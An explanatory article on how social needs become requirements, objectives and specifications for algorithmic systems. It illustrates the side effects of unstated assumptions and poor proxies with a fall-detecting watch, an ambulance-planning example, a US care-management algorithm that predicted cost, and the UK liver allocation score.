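# Turning a social need into requirements for an AI system, and the side effects of what is left out

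## From a social need to a specification

An artificial intelligence (AI) system for a public purpose usually begins with a problem described in ordinary words, such as ambulances arriving too late, or old people falling and lying for hours before anyone finds them. A computer cannot work from that description, so before a team builds or trains anything, someone has to translate it into things the system can record, a score it should maximize or minimize, and limits it has to keep. The translation leaves things out, and these omissions can harm people even when the system does exactly what its builders specified.

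Software engineers met this difficulty long before machine learning became common. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) distinguished two kinds of failure in computer-based systems. The first comes from plain programming errors, and his example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine. In the second, the hardware runs correctly and the software satisfies its specification, but the results are wrong, sometimes disastrously, because the people who wrote the requirements missed something, put it badly or misunderstood the world around the machine.

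Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering that tries to prevent the second kind of failure by finding, writing, checking and revising requirements. Engineers recognised from the 1970s on that poor requirements lay behind many late, costly and disappointing projects, and a research community with its own conferences and journals formed in the 1990s, as van Lamsweerde recounts in *From Worlds to Machines*. Its practitioners interview stakeholders (anyone who uses a system or is affected by it), watch them at work and show them prototypes. Many programmers find this work tedious. To show why it matters, the 2023 slides for *Gathering Requirements*, a lecture in a Carnegie Mellon University course, cite the US National Research Council, which in 2007 attributed only 3% of fatal software accidents to bugs in code.

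### Down the chain

CMU's *Gathering Requirements*, the textbook chapter that goes with those slides, uses the example of a smartwatch that detects falls. The watch senses movement, software infers whether the wearer has fallen, and the wearer's phone calls for help.

The chain starts with a societal need, a condition in the world that people want changed, stated without reference to any technology. For the watch, that condition might be that older people who fall and cannot get up go too long without help. Human and Watkins (2022) separate needs from "satisfiers", the things or activities that meet a need in a particular context. Bread, rice or carrots, for example, can meet the need for nutrition. The watch is one satisfier. Others are a pendant with an alarm button, though stigma put people off wearing those, and a neighbour who knocks every morning. A council that starts from "we need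 fall-detecting watches" has skipped comparing these options. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) reports that the World Economic Forum advises against this in its guidelines for governments that buy AI. Buyers are told to write a clear problem statement and leave the details of the solution open, since they may discover that they were treating a symptom.

The next step is to write a requirement, which states what must be true in the world once the system is in use. For example, when a wearer falls and cannot get up, emergency responders must come to where the wearer is lying. The requirement does not yet mention sensors or data. Many of the most important requirements are end-use requirements, which cover how the system must perform, or what it must respect, in the setting where it is used and for the people there. The watch has to work for an 85-year-old who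 lives alone, and it has to send help to the garden if that is where the wearer fell. CMU's example of a wrong requirement neglects this last point, so responders are sent to an empty house.

The next step is harder because the software can't observe falls directly; it only has readings from an accelerometer and a gyroscope. The designers want to know whether a person has fallen and needs help. This is the construct, the thing one wants to know or improve, which may not be directly measurable. To train a model, they need a target variable, a recorded quantity for the model to predict. Suppose they count an alarm as a real fall unless the wearer pressed "I'm fine". The button press is then a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the construct. It is a doubtful proxy because some people feel embarrassed after a fall and press the button from the floor, so a real fall is labeled as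 a false alarm in the data used to train the next version of the model.

The designers also have to decide what counts as doing well. An objective is the quantity a system is built to make as large or as small as possible, such as the share of recorded falls that the watch detects. With only this objective, the best watch would raise the alarm at every movement, which would detect every fall but be useless. So the designers add a constraint, a condition that any acceptable solution must meet however well it scores on the objective, such as no more than one false alarm per wearer per month. Shen and colleagues describe the opposite problem in a self-driving car, which may never make a turn at a busy junction if its designers encode "drive safely" as "always give way".

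The chain ends in a specification, which states what the system must do in terms of its inputs and outputs. In the example from CMU, the controller must issue the output "call emergency responder" 30 seconds after it receives the input "fall detected", unless the wearer presses the button first. A programmer can implement that without knowing anything about old age. The learned part of the watch has a much looser specification. It should report a fall when the sensor readings resemble those from falls in its training data. Whoever collected and labelled those data therefore wrote part of the specification, perhaps without realizing it.

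### The rule of Zave and Jackson

Nothing in the specification of the watch mentions a person on the floor. Why should meeting it bring anyone help? Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, who worked together on requirements at AT&T Bell Laboratories, gave the general answer in a series of papers in the 1990s. Zave names "Four dark corners of requirements engineering", from 1997, as the one in which the framework matured, and sums up its message on requirements in a line: "the environment is not the most important thing--it is the only thing". The rule itself is short:

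ASM ∧ SPEC ⊨ REQ

SPEC is the specification and REQ is the requirement. ASM stands for the domain assumptions, the beliefs about the setting that must be true for a system that meets its specification to also meet the requirement. ∧ means "and", and ⊨ means "entails", so the requirement is met in every situation where the assumptions are true and the system meets its specification. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) teach the formula to students as the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula in *A reference model for requirements engineering*. For the watch, the assumptions include that the wearer has it on, the GPS position is right, the phone has a signal and responders answer the call.

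ASM describes what is true whatever the machine does, while SPEC and REQ describe what someone would like to be true. Jackson borrowed terms from grammar for this difference: assumptions are in the indicative mood, and requirements and specifications are in the optative mood. Designers can negotiate or weaken a requirement or specification, but they cannot negotiate a fact such as whether a phone has a signal in a cellar.

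In *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, Jackson and Zave (1995) worked through a full example of a coin-operated turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. The zoo wants nobody to enter without paying, so the number of entries must never exceed the number of coins inserted. The controlling computer cannot enforce this directly. It receives a signal when a visitor inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, but not when a visitor enters. It also cannot make anyone pay, and can only lock and unlock the turnstile.

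Three facts about the turnstile close the gap. Pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push, so entries never outnumber pushes. Visitors cannot push a locked barrier. Hydraulic damping keeps pushes at least 760 milliseconds apart. Jackson and Zave could therefore write a specification that mentions only coins, pushes and the lock. Whenever the barrier is unlocked and there have been as many pushes as coins, the machine must lock it within 760 milliseconds and keep it locked until someone inserts another coin. Pushes then never exceed coins, so entries don't either, and the requirement is met. A second requirement is that the machine must not keep out anyone who has paid, so it must also unlock the barrier within 250 milliseconds when coins outnumber pushes. If the damping wears out, a second visitor can get in on one coin even though the program still meets its specification.

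In Warsaw in 1993, Lufthansa Flight 2904 landed in rain and strong wind, and the pilot could not engage the thrust reversers in time to slow the aircraft enough. The software was meant to meet a sensible requirement, that reversers never engage in the air. Software cannot directly detect whether a plane is in the air, so the designers relied on sensors. According to CMU, the software blocked the reversers unless it registered at least 6.3 tons of weight on each landing gear or wheels turning faster than 72 knots. On the wet runway the wheels skimmed over the water and turned too slowly, and the wind kept the weight off one landing gear. For several seconds the software treated a plane on the ground as a plane in flight, as specified, and the aircraft overran the runway. Van Lamsweerde is more careful about the cause and writes only that the incident "might have resulted" from such a wrong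 belief about wheels and runways.

Valid reasoning from a false assumption can produce a faulty requirement. Van Lamsweerde imagines a car that releases its handbrake automatically when the driver wants to set off. The designers assume that a driver who wants to start presses the accelerator, that this raises the engine speed, and that nothing else does. They correctly deduce from these assumptions that the car should release the brake when the engine speed rises. But on a hot day the air conditioner starts and raises the engine speed, so the brake releases when the driver doesn't want to move. An engineer who had defined the problem as brake control might well never have looked at the air conditioning. Van Lamsweerde's remedy is obstacle analysis, in which engineers take each assumption in turn, suppose it is false, and search for what could make it so.

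The assumptions have a further weakness when a system acts on people. Jackson pointed out that they must describe the world as it will be after the machine is installed, and that the machine's operation may change that world in ways that are hard to predict. He named traffic patterns and human habits as notorious cases. The watch's designers, for example, assume that people wear it. After a few false alarms, each with an unnecessary call to a carer, some people take it off for gardening. The system then has less reliable data about gardening and raises more false alarms during it.

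The rule gives a team something definite to check. In the procedure in the CMU slides, the team states the requirement, marks the boundary between machine and world, lists the assumptions, writes the specification and tests whether the entailment holds. If it does not, the team starts again. Checking the logic is easier than judging whether the assumptions are true, which requires knowledge of the setting. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a survey of research in the field, describes the validation of requirements as highly dependent on domain knowledge. The check also tests a specification only against the requirements that somebody wrote down, so a watch that wakes its wearer every night can pass if nobody wrote down that it must not.

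### What an optimiser does with an omission

Unwritten requirements are an old problem, but they matter more when a system works by optimisation, which means searching many possible solutions for the one that scores best on the objective. An invented example shows why.

An ambulance service covers a town, where 90% of the calls come from, and a village, with the other 10%. The service can station its vehicles in two ways. Under plan A an ambulance takes 8 minutes to reach a caller in the town and 14 minutes to reach one in the village. Under plan B it takes 7 and 20. The service chooses the mean response time as its objective, to be made as small as possible:

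Plan A: 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 14 = 8.6 minutes

Plan B: 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 20 = 8.3 minutes

Minimising the mean selects plan B. Villagers now wait six minutes longer than under plan A, which is likely to decide whether someone whose heart has stopped survives. The longer wait is a side effect, a change caused by the system that its objective did not call for, and it is unwanted because it harms something people value. The arithmetic is correct and the data are unbiased, but the town makes nine times as many calls, so each minute saved there offsets nine minutes added in the village. Plan B would have the lower mean until the wait in the village reached 23 minutes.

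Suppose the planners add a constraint that no place may wait longer than 15 minutes. Plan B is then ruled out, whatever its mean, and the search returns plan A. They could get the same result by changing the weights, since plan A scores better if the village counts for more than one seventh of the total, instead of one tenth. Which method is better depends on what people want. With a weight, the village's wait can grow if the town gains enough in return. A limit prevents that beyond 15 minutes, but cutting a wait from 14 minutes to 10 makes no difference to it. Neither the weight nor the limit comes from the data. Plan A is better for the village and plan B for the town, so neither beats the other on both counts. Algorithms can list all the options of this sort, which economists call the Pareto front, but a person has to choose among them. Shen and colleagues add that choosing weights gets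 more complicated with every term designers put into an objective.

Plan B's calculation included the village's minutes at a low weight, but anything missing from both the objective and the constraints has a weight of zero. A plan C might respect the 15-minute limit and reach the town in 7.9 minutes and the village in 14. Its mean is 8.51 minutes, about five seconds better than plan A, but it gains those seconds by cancelling the crews' rest breaks. The search uses only the objective and constraints the planners wrote, so it selects plan C, and would do so even for a gain of a hundredth of a second. A human planner with the same instructions would probably have kept the breaks, because she knows what a tired paramedic is like.

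An omission becomes dangerous when the thing left out competes with the objective for the same time, money or staff, because giving some of it up then improves the score. The planners also left out the colour of the vehicles, but that does no harm because repainting an ambulance does not make it faster. The danger also grows with the number of options. Somebody can read two plans and notice the effect on the village, but nobody will read a million rosters, and a program that compares that many is far more likely to find one that gains a few seconds by giving up something nobody thought to protect.

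Value-sensitive design is one attempt to help a team find what it has forgotten to write down. Batya Friedman and colleagues, including Peter Kahn and Alan Borning, developed it from the 1990s on, in research on how people interact with computers. It identifies the values of stakeholders, such as privacy, dignity or autonomy, and turns them into technical requirements through conceptual, empirical and technical work. It gives particular attention to people who are affected by a system but never use it. For the fall-detecting watch, a team might start from the wearer's privacy, derive the requirement that only responders learn where the wearer is, and only after a fall, and then specify that the software transmits no location before it has issued a call for help. In the ambulance example, the team would have talked to the crews and learned about the breaks.

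### Four faults

A system can meet its specification and still fail to meet the need, or harm other people in meeting it. The cause is usually one of four faults: a poor proxy, a missing constraint, a false domain assumption or a disputed need. A system can have several of these faults, and it helps to distinguish them because fixing one does little to fix the others.

A poor proxy is a recorded quantity that diverges from the construct it stands for. The "I'm fine" button is one. *AI for the Common Good?!* (Berendt, 2018) gives another example, software that advises police where to patrol for drugs. If the data record arrests, the software can send officers to places with many past arrests, which may not be the places where people use the most drugs. A more accurate model would only predict the wrong quantity more accurately. The designers have to measure something else, or at least compare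 the proxy with an independent measurement of what they care about. A poor proxy is a kind of false assumption, that the record tracks the reality, but it deserves its own name because in machine learning the whole system is fitted to the target variable, so an error there affects every prediction.

Measurements can be perfect even when a constraint is missing. In the ambulance example, response times are recorded correctly and short ones are good, but the specification omits a condition that people took for granted, such as the longest tolerable wait or rest for the crews. Writing the condition down is easy once someone notices that it is missing. Noticing is harder, and often happens only after the system has produced a result that appals people.

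When a domain assumption is false, the requirement is right and the program does what it should, but the setting differs from what the designers assumed or has changed since. In an example from the CMU chapter, a team trains a fall-detecting watch on data from one network of senior homes, then sells it to people whose plush carpets change the pattern of acceleration in a fall. The designers can collect new data, add a sensor, monitor the assumption while the system is in use, or promise less. The chapter describes incorrect assumptions as a much more pressing problem than coding mistakes in almost every discussion of safety, security and fairness, although most testing tools look for coding mistakes.

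Disagreement can start earlier, over what ought to change. Berendt asks what "the drug problem" is and lists seven candidates: people use drugs; people sell them; certain people, such as the poor, use them; users commit crimes; users become homeless or ill; users die early; or, for an addict in withdrawal, there are not enough drugs. Each version leads to a different system. If the problem is that users die, the answer may be to accept that overdoses happen and counteract them quickly, and a program's success at reducing sales is irrelevant. Some of the people concerned, such as users in prison or Colombians who live with the power of the cartels, also have difficulty getting their version heard. Berendt also worries that an engineer must settle on one formal version before starting work, and that everyone then tends to forget there was a choice.

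Jackson and Zave asked in passing whether their turnstile requirement was really about controlling a barrier, admitting visitors or the zoo's profits. If it was about profits, the developers might advise selling the land. The ambulance plans raise the same question. Over every hundred calls, plan B saves the town 90 minutes and adds 60 for the village, and a resident of the town could defend it in good faith as the plan that does the most good. The 15-minute limit settles that argument in the village's favour. Requirements engineering can expose the disagreement and record who decided it, but it cannot prove from assumptions and specifications that the village was right.

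## A health programme that predicted cost instead of illness

A well-documented case of a poor proxy comes from the United States, where health systems and insurers run "high-risk care management" programmes for patients with complex illnesses. The programmes provide dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help with coordinating treatment. Places are limited because the programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to pick out candidates. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored roughly 200 million people a year.

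The health systems wanted to know which patients would benefit most from a place in the programme. That is hard to predict, since nobody can observe the same patient over the same year both with and without it. They therefore assumed that the patients with the greatest need for care would benefit most. The developer needed a recorded quantity to stand for need, and chose each patient's total medical costs in the coming year as the target variable. The construct had now changed twice, from benefit to need and from need to spending, and each change relied on a domain assumption about patients.

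### Equal scores, unequal illness

Outside researchers seldom see more of a commercial algorithm than its results, but Obermeyer and colleagues had the inputs, scores, objective and patients' later medical records from a large academic hospital that used the software. Their sample covered 2013 to 2015 and included 6,079 insured patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. The software calculated a risk score from the previous year's insurance claims, using each patient's age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs. It did not use race. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

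The researchers compared Black and White patients who had the same score. If R is the score and Y is some outcome, the score is unbiased in their sense when

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

which means that at each score the average outcome is the same in both groups. Statisticians call this calibration, and the result depends on what one puts in for Y. With cost as Y, the two sides were nearly equal. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. With illness as Y, they were far apart. At the 97th percentile Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients with the same score also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, so the gap was not just a quirk of how doctors record diagnoses.

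Both results can be true because insurance claims record the care that patients received, and equally ill patients do not all receive the same care. Black patients generated on average $1,801 less in costs a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. If a White patient with four conditions costs $10,000 a year and a Black patient with four conditions costs $8,199, a model that predicts cost accurately has to give the Black patient a lower score. It can do so without data on race, because last year's costs and procedures already differ. The Black patient would need another $1,801 in costs to reach the White patient's score, and those costs usually come from more illness. At the threshold, the Black patient is therefore usually sicker than the White patient.

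Obermeyer and colleagues drew on earlier research to explain the lower spending. Poverty keeps even insured people from care through distance, lack of transport, and the demands of jobs and children. Race also has effects apart from poverty. In one trial, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. Many Black patients distrust the health system, and psychologists have found that doctors perceive Black patients' tolerance of pain differently. Black patients also had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, as one would expect if treatment often came late.

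Overall averages hid this. Care for Black patients in the sample cost $8,442 a year, 12% more than the $7,540 for White patients, but Black patients had 58% more active chronic conditions.

Of the patients above the automatic threshold, 17.7% were Black. To measure the distortion, the researchers simulated replacing White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share to 46.5%. That figure measures the size of the gap, but a hospital could not expect to reach it with better software, because the simulation relied on race and on the illnesses that patients turned out to have. A simple audit could also have missed the problem. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample, so an auditor who compared the 17.7% only with that share might have concluded that the software favoured them.

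Doctors largely decided who enrolled, so they could have corrected for the scores, but they did so very little. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores. The difference was not statistically significant. If doctors had picked the patients with the worst predicted health in each band, the share would have been 26.9%.

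### Three target variables compared

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data to find out how much the choice of target mattered. The models differed only in what they predicted: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. None used race. The researchers trained them on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The table shows the share of all costs and conditions in the test data that came from the 3% of patients each model ranked highest, and the percentage of those patients who were Black.

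| Model trained to predict | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the prediction target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. The new top group accounted for a smaller share of total costs but almost the same share of avoidable costs.

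Even a hospital that cared only about money had reason to doubt total cost as the target. Care management saves money by preventing medical crises, but it increases spending on primary care and help at home. Total cost therefore includes much spending that the programme cannot reduce. The model trained on avoidable costs predicted both avoidable costs and illness better than the model trained on total cost.

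After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the work on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 insured patients, and confirmed the result. By one measure of bias, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then changed the target to an index that combined health with cost, keeping the sample, inputs and training process the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. This is good evidence that the target caused most of the bias, but the trial rescored existing records and so could not show whether any patient got better care. In 2019 the researchers were working unpaid with the manufacturer towards a version for general release.

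### Testing a proxy before building on it

Social scientists have long measured things that no instrument records, such as intelligence or social class. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) proposes that people who build software borrow their methods. For the care programme, a team would first write down the construct, meaning what it wants to measure, then list the recorded quantities that could stand in for it and test each one.

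One thing to test is reliability, which means that repeated measurements agree as long as the thing measured has not changed. Cost was never weak there, since insurers record it carefully. The difficulty was construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures what it is supposed to capture. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects:

- Face validity: the values look plausible.
- Content validity: the measure covers the whole construct and nothing else. A measure can fall short by stopping early, as when the British formula for allocating donor livers counts predicted survival only up to five years.
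- Convergent validity: it agrees with established measures of the same thing.
- Discriminant validity: it does not track some other construct more closely than it should.
- Predictive validity: it predicts related facts that did not go into it.
- Hypothesis validity: it bears out what researchers already believe about the construct.
- Consequential validity: the effects of using it are ones that people can accept.

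Cost has face validity because sicker people generally do cost more, and a team that checked only this would have accepted it. Its content validity is poor because it reflects a patient's access to care as well as their health. Its predictive validity is also poor. Patients with equal predicted costs should have had similar blood pressure and blood sugar, but these differed between the two groups.

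Avoidable cost is closer to the programme's purpose, but some people go to an emergency department because they are very ill, and others because they have no doctor who will see them sooner. Black patients in the hospital's data averaged 0.35 emergency visits a year, compared with 0.19 for White patients, although they made fewer outpatient visits. It may be right to count both kinds of patient in a programme meant to prevent emergencies, but avoidable cost would be doubtful as a general measure of illness.

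The number of active chronic conditions comes closest to measuring illness itself, but it gives mild high blood pressure the same weight as heart failure. The cost data suggest that this matters. The $1,801 gap between Black and White patients with equal counts shrinks to $1,144 when one compares patients with the same particular illnesses, so the two groups did not have the same mix of conditions. The count also leaves out any condition that nobody has diagnosed.

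The team has to repeat these checks for each group of patients, because a measure can be accurate on average and wrong for a minority. Ordinary testing will not reveal this. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) points out that developers usually test a model on data labelled by the same process as the training data. If the label is wrong for one group, it is wrong in the test as well, and the accuracy figure shows only how well the model predicts the label. The team needs evidence that does not depend on the label, such as the laboratory results that exposed the gap at the hospital.

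The problem is easier to see in hindsight, but researchers had already known for at least two decades that less is spent on Black patients than on White patients with the same needs. Jackson and Zave's rule would have required the developer to write down "equally ill patients cost the same" as a domain assumption. Anyone who then checked it would have found it was false.

### Drawing the causes with the people affected

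A team can check an assumption only if it notices that it has made one. *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020) attributed the decision to predict cost to an unspoken causal theory that sicker patients of any background spend more on care and that little else affects spending. The managers, analysts and engineers who hold such theories often have no experience of the lives of the people affected. The researchers, most of them at Google, therefore proposed that developers work out the causes together with the communities a system will affect.

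In their method, people draw a problem as a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. A plus sign on an arrow means that the two quantities rise and fall together, and a minus sign means that one falls when the other rises. In their lending example, defaults lower a group's average credit score (minus). A higher average score brings the group more loans (plus) and so more borrowers, whose payments and defaults change the score again. A more formal version of the diagram tracks how quantities build up over time, and participants can run it as a simulation. Unlike an interview or a focus group, the method is meant to teach community members to build such models themselves.

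A diagram for the care programme might start with trust. A patient who distrusts hospitals sees doctors less often, which leads to lower spending and a lower score. Fewer visits also lead to fewer diagnoses, so the recorded number of chronic conditions depends on access to care too, which is easy to miss in a table of results. *Using societal context knowledge to foster the responsible application of AI* (Martin, 2023) lists underdiagnosis among the factors that the software's designers left out. If doctors miss more illness in Black patients than in White ones, the true gap was larger than the recorded 4.8 against 3.8, and a model trained on diagnosed conditions would still rank some Black patients too low. Comparing spending with diagnoses can't detect this, because both are too low for the same reason. Patients whose doctors sent them home without a diagnosis may well know that illness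 is being missed.

Google's team tried the method with members of Data 4 Black Lives on a related problem, the shortage of medical data about marginalised groups. In their diagram, trust in medical care is the main lever, since more trust would lead to more screening and therefore more data. According to Martin, community groups have learned the basics and started drawing diagrams within two hours. *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary*, a companion paper from 2020, also gives such groups the task of defining and negotiating what fairness means in their own setting.

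An arrow in a diagram is a hypothesis that someone has to check against data. Martin and colleagues think that involving Black patients would probably have prevented the choice to predict cost. That is plausible, but they don't test it, and a developer who heard the patients' objection might still have used cost because the claims data were readily available.

### The objection that every label is flawed

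A developer could reply that there is no good alternative to cost as a label, and that switching to diagnoses would swap one error for another. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that health has many dimensions and no single precise measure. Diagnoses depend on doctors, and emergency visits depend on access to care. Cost is at least well measured and readily available, and the whole industry relied on it. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten of the most widely used algorithms in 2016, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

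Jacobs and Wallach insist that validity is always a matter of degree, so a team doesn't need a perfect label, only grounds for preferring one flawed label to another. Comparing the three models provides such grounds. They are fairly similar in how well they find costly and ill patients, yet the share of Black patients in the top group ranges from 14.1% to 26.7%. It also matters who bears the errors. Random errors in a label reduce accuracy somewhat and can affect any patient, but errors that follow race place members of the same group lower on the list every year. A team can also combine labels with different weaknesses, as in the manufacturer's index.

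The objection still has some force, because none of the three labels measures benefit, and the sickest patient may be past the point where extra appointments help. To measure benefit, a hospital would have to assign some places at random and compare the results. A hospital that sees the programme mainly as a way to save money could also openly defend a cost label. Tests of validity cannot settle that disagreement, because it is about which need the programme should serve. But the stated goal of the software in the study was to predict complex health needs, so its makers could not use that defence.

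### After 2019

The findings describe one product in the mid-2010s. Obermeyer and colleagues hoped that other manufacturers would copy the fix. In June 2026, Obermeyer was still discussing how far the industry had come, in an interview for *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026), a podcast episode from KFF, an American health policy research organisation. Researchers have meanwhile applied the measurement approach to newer systems. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's aspects of validity to large language models used as judges, where the model's verdict is the proxy.

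A growing number of medical specialties and institutions have moved away from tools that take race into account, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026). The care-management software had a different fault. It already left race out, and its bias came from predicting cost instead of illness.

The unequal care behind the cost gap has also persisted. TechTarget's *Racial health disparities still impact U.S. as policy changes loom* reports that a Commonwealth Fund analysis found racial gaps in health system performance in nearly every state. Black women are among the most likely to have mammograms but the most likely to die of breast cancer, partly because their follow-up tests come late. A developer who used the number of screenings as a proxy for good care would make a similar mistake and overestimate the quality of care Black women receive.

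In May 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule against discrimination in health care, with a section on "patient care decision support tools" (Federal Register, 2024). According to ADA News, a publication of the American Dental Association, organisations under the rule must take steps to identify and mitigate discrimination when they use clinical algorithms and predictive analytics. A federal court later struck down the provisions on gender identity, but HHS (2026) announced in June that the rule's "core protections remain in effect".

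HHS has since dropped disparate impact as a test of discrimination under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) examines. A practice has a disparate impact when it is neutral on its face but harms one group more than others. The cost label closely fits that description, since the software never used race and could cause harm without anyone intending it. A Title VI complaint to HHS about such a label would now probably be harder to win.

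On 28 October 2026 the federal office that certifies health record software published a rule that removes its risk-management and "source attribute" requirements for decision-support tools. Source attributes are details of how a tool was made. The rule takes effect on 28 December. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) advises developers of predictive tools to check which obligations they still have under customer contracts, medical device regulation and nondiscrimination law.

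## Liver allocation in the United Kingdom

The designers of the British scheme for allocating donor livers wanted each liver to add as much time as possible to somebody's life, so they predicted survival. This target variable was much closer to their purpose than medical costs were to illness. But they predicted survival only over the next five years, and that limit put many older patients ahead of younger ones.

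The UK does not have enough donated livers for everyone who needs one. At the end of March 2025, 584 adults were on the active waiting list, according to the British Liver Trust's *Potential for hundreds more liver transplants* (2026). Some patients die while they wait, and others become too ill to survive the operation. Until 2018, livers went to transplant centres by geographic zone, and each centre chose among its own patients by their estimated need. In March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that manages organ donation, introduced the National Liver Offering Scheme, which offers many livers to named patients on one national list. *National Liver Offering Scheme*, an NHS Blood and Transplant web page, lists more life-years from transplanted livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list as the expected results.

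### Need, utility and benefit

In November 2013, a temporary working group began to compare ways of offering livers. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the group was asked to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined the list. If the group had measured survival only from the operation, a scheme could have scored well by giving livers to the healthiest patients, because those who died waiting would not have been counted.

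The British Liver Trust, a charity that helped gather patients' views on the scheme, describes three goals that the NHS considered. Allocation by need gives the liver to the sickest patient. Fewer people then die waiting, but the sickest may not live as long after surgery. Allocation by utility gives it to the patient who will probably live longest with it, which makes the sickest less likely to get one. Allocation by benefit compares how long each patient is likely to live with and without a transplant, and gives the liver to the one who gains the most time.

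*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) describes how the designers tested these goals. They used the UK Transplant Registry to build two statistical models, M1 to predict survival on the waiting list and M2 to predict survival after a transplant. The Transplant Benefit Score (TBS) combines the two. They then simulated who would have received each liver under M1 alone, M2 alone and the TBS, using patients whose records they had not used to build the models. They compared deaths on the waiting list and life-years, and the TBS did best. The designers had therefore checked their objective against the stated requirement, at least in simulation.

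### How the score ranks patients

NHS Blood and Transplant defines transplant benefit as a patient's expected survival with a particular donated liver, minus the same patient's expected survival without a transplant. In the score, both terms cover only five years. Let S₁(t) be the probability, from M1, that the patient is still alive after t years without a transplant. Let S₂(t) be the probability, from M2, that the patient is alive t years after receiving this liver. Then

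TBS = ∫₀⁵ S₂(t) dt − ∫₀⁵ S₁(t) dt

Each integral is the area under a survival curve, which equals the average number of days that patients like this one would live within the five years.

Some accounts, including the British Liver Trust's explanation for patients, instead describe the score as the difference between a patient's chances of being alive in five years with and without a transplant. The two versions can rank people differently. Suppose that without a transplant one patient will certainly die within a month and another after four years. Neither would be alive at five years, so a score based on chances would treat them as equally urgent, while a score based on time lived would give the first patient far more priority.

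*Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* lists 21 facts about the recipient and seven about the donor as inputs, so a patient's score changes with each liver. The models are regressions that move a baseline survival curve up or down according to the patient's characteristics. If 80% of reference patients survive a year and someone's characteristics double the risk, that person's chance is 0.8², or 64%. The ranking also depends on recent data, and NHS Blood and Transplant reminds centres in *Compliance with Sequential Data Collection Submission* (2025) to send regular updates on every patient who is actively waiting.

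TBS ranks patients for only some donated livers. When a donor has died of brain death, the liver goes first to higher-priority patients, such as people whose liver has suddenly failed, children with hepatoblastoma (a liver cancer), and patients who also need a heart, lung or intestine. If the donor was young and healthy enough, surgeons may split the liver and give the left part to a child or small adult. A random draw then sends about one in ten of the remaining livers to patients with "variant syndromes", which are less common reasons for a transplant. The scheme ranks these patients mostly by waiting time. The other nine in ten livers go to patients with chronic liver disease or liver cancer, ranked by TBS.

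The centre treating the patient with the highest score has 45 minutes to respond and may accept the liver only for that patient. If its surgeons decline, the offer passes to the patient with the next highest score. Livers that everyone declines go into a fast-track process open to other patients.

Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped are instead offered first to the nearest centre, where doctors choose the recipient. These livers carry roughly twice the risk of graft failure, so many go unused. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* counted 6,691 livers of this kind offered between March 2018 and September 2025, which led to 1,699 transplants. Over the same period, 6,147 livers were offered from donors after brain death, which led to 4,924 transplants.

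### What five years did to the meaning of benefit

The scheme can disadvantage younger patients, even though the official definition of benefit suggests it would favour them because they have more years to gain. An invented example shows why. The figures are average years of life.

| Patient and period counted | Without a transplant | With a transplant | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger patient, next five years | 4.0 | 4.6 | 0.6 |
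| Older patient, next five years | 2.5 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Younger patient, whole life | 8 | 35 | 27 |
| Older patient, whole life | 3 | 12 | 9 |

The younger patient gains three times as much from a transplant as the older one over a lifetime, but the older patient gains more than three times as much within five years, and so gets the liver. Both sets of figures can be accurate, because the younger patient will probably survive most of the next five years without a transplant. The decades that a transplant would add come after those five years, so the score excludes them.

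Better surgery would not change this order. If the operation never failed, the younger patient would live all five years, a gain of 1.0 year, which is still half the older patient's gain. The younger patient would move up most reliably if their illness got worse.

The limit also makes one half of the score, the predicted survival time with a transplant, nearly the same for most groups. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that about 85% of recipients survive five years, so the prediction is around 4.5 years for most groups. The ranking then depends mainly on how long each patient would live without a transplant, which means that a score officials introduced to measure benefit mostly measures need.

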